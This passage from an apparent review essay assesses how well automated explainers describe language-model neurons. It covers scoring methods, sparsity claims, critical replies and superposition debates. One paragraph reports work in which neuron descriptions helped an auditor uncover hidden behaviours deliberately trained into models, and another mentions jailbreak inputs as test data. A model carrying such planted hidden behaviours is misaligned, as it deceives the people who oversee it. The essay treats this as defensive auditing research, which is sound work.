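In the simulation test, the judge predicted activations token by token where the neuron fires strongly. The researchers removed the neuron and put the predicted activations in its place, which undid 73 percent of the damage that they considered restorable. Suppose that removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement recovers 0.008 of this. A simulation that recovers 0.0058 then scores 73 percent. OpenAI's ablation scoring also put simulated activations into the network, but it compared them with the neuron's mean activation and did not divide by the best possible recovery, so the two scores can't be compared directly.

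**Input synthesis.** The judge used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that only matched a coincidence in the top excerpts probably wouldn't make this possible. However, one successful text doesn't show that the description covers everything that triggers the neuron. For example, a text full of references to Colorado might produce a record activation in the Colorado neuron without showing whether it also responds to tornadoes.

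### What a neuron contributes

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

The 1 percent figure describes single cases, so more than 1 percent of neurons could be polysemantic. A neuron could contribute one concept in one text and a different concept in another without ever contributing both together. The figure also covers only neurons' outputs. Since a neuron can have unrelated triggers and a single output, as the "John" neuron does, part of the disagreement over polysemanticity may be about whether people are describing triggers or outputs.

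They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If so, an explainer can often interpret the output without first working out which layer will use it.

### Why the figures rose

Explainers have improved since GPT-4 in 2023, and Goodfire's agents can run experiments, whereas GPT-4 mostly read a few excerpts. How much this contributed to the change in scores is still hard to tell. OpenAI's slow gains from larger explainers suggest a modest effect, but its largest explainer was GPT-4. The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne tested did no better than a one-step explainer. Running a current agent on GPT-2 XL and scoring its explanations exactly as in 2023 would isolate the explainer's effect, but nobody appears to have published such a run.

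Scores also depend on the subject model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with one trained to keep only its strongest activations. In the test used for both models, GPT-4o mini described a neuron's top contexts, then used the description to classify ten activating and ten silent texts. Over 100 random neurons, accuracy averaged 0.866 for the sparse model, 43 percent higher than for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The ordinary model must therefore have scored about 0.61, when guessing would give 0.5.

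That result also counts in Goodfire's favour, since it shows that detection against text that doesn't activate the neuron doesn't guarantee a high score. But the higher scores came from a model designed for sparsity, so they can't show that ordinary models have become easier to explain. OpenAI found lower scores for larger models, while Cammarata reports results similar to those for Qwen3-32B in models with up to trillions of parameters. Changes in architecture could explain the difference, as he argues for InceptionV1, but so could the change in method.

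The unit of description has also become smaller. A neuron that fires positively on legal terms and negatively on recipes has two unrelated triggers, but each pole (its positive or negative side) has only one. If 90 percent of poles had one trigger and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81 percent of neurons would have one trigger at each pole. Describing modes separately and ignoring weak activations also makes short descriptions easier to write. Ignoring weak activations is justified if they have little effect, so the argument depends heavily on Goodfire's sparsity result.

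Much of the apparent progress probably comes from the switch from simulation scores to detection accuracy. EleutherAI describes detection as an easier task than simulation, and the same description can score very differently on the two. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in each of ten 64-token passages and nowhere in ten others. Using a vague description, a judge recognises all ten passages but marks 16 tokens in each, including the right one. Detection accuracy is 100 percent, but the simulation score is 0.23. Comparing an average simulation score of 0.15 in 2023 with a detection accuracy of 95 percent in 2026 therefore doesn't show how much the descriptions improved.

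### Critical responses

The essay drew sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) relays some of it from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who worked with Huang on the 2023 tests of OpenAI's explanations, called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

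The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tests the sparsity result by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising more than 2.9 percent. Between the smallest and the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If a tenth of those 286,000 neurons had no clear function, a full account of how the model processes a single token would include about 29,000 neurons that nobody could describe simply.

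The reply also points out that Goodfire left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Under Goodfire's rule, the model keeps 7.8 percent of its active neurons when that expert is excluded and about 18 percent when it is included. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them to stay within the same loss. This weakens the headline figure, though the model is still quite sparse.

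Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may also look more selective than they are. If the router sends mostly chemistry text to one expert, that expert's neurons will have chemistry in their top excerpts regardless of what they compute. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Sorting the tokens therefore explained much of the apparent selectivity. But inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

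testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on the texts used. Interpretability is most useful when a model behaves unexpectedly, so the post asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, strange tokens that trigger odd behaviour, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The experiments with different corpora give good reason to take this seriously, because an explanation that scored well on one kind of text often failed to describe the feature on another.

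Researchers also still disagree about whether neurons are in superposition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start from the more common view that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream has a greater need for compression and partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, most neurons could in principle have short descriptions, but that wouldn't make any particular description correct.

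### Known answers for the new methods

No published test seems to have evaluated either Transluce's explainer or Goodfire's agents on individual units with known answers. The closest work is by Shone and Dunlap, who used labelled texts and models with planted behaviours. They selected neurons based on each neuron's top passages, automated description and outputs, then used the selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. These results show that the descriptions and outputs are useful together, but a search can succeed even if many individual descriptions are incomplete.

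Researchers could run a more direct test with little effort. Transluce's tuned explainer no longer has a neuron puzzle in its prompt, so they could try it on all 19 puzzles. Goodfire's agents could investigate the 60 FIND functions that respond to two concepts, without being told the number of concepts. Since FIND's functions have no internal circuits to trace, this would test only the agents' experiments and descriptions. To test the modes as well, researchers would have to build two known triggers into a trained network and see whether the agents report both. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90 percent claim. This would be more systematic than one person's judgement, but it would still lack a known answer for each neuron.
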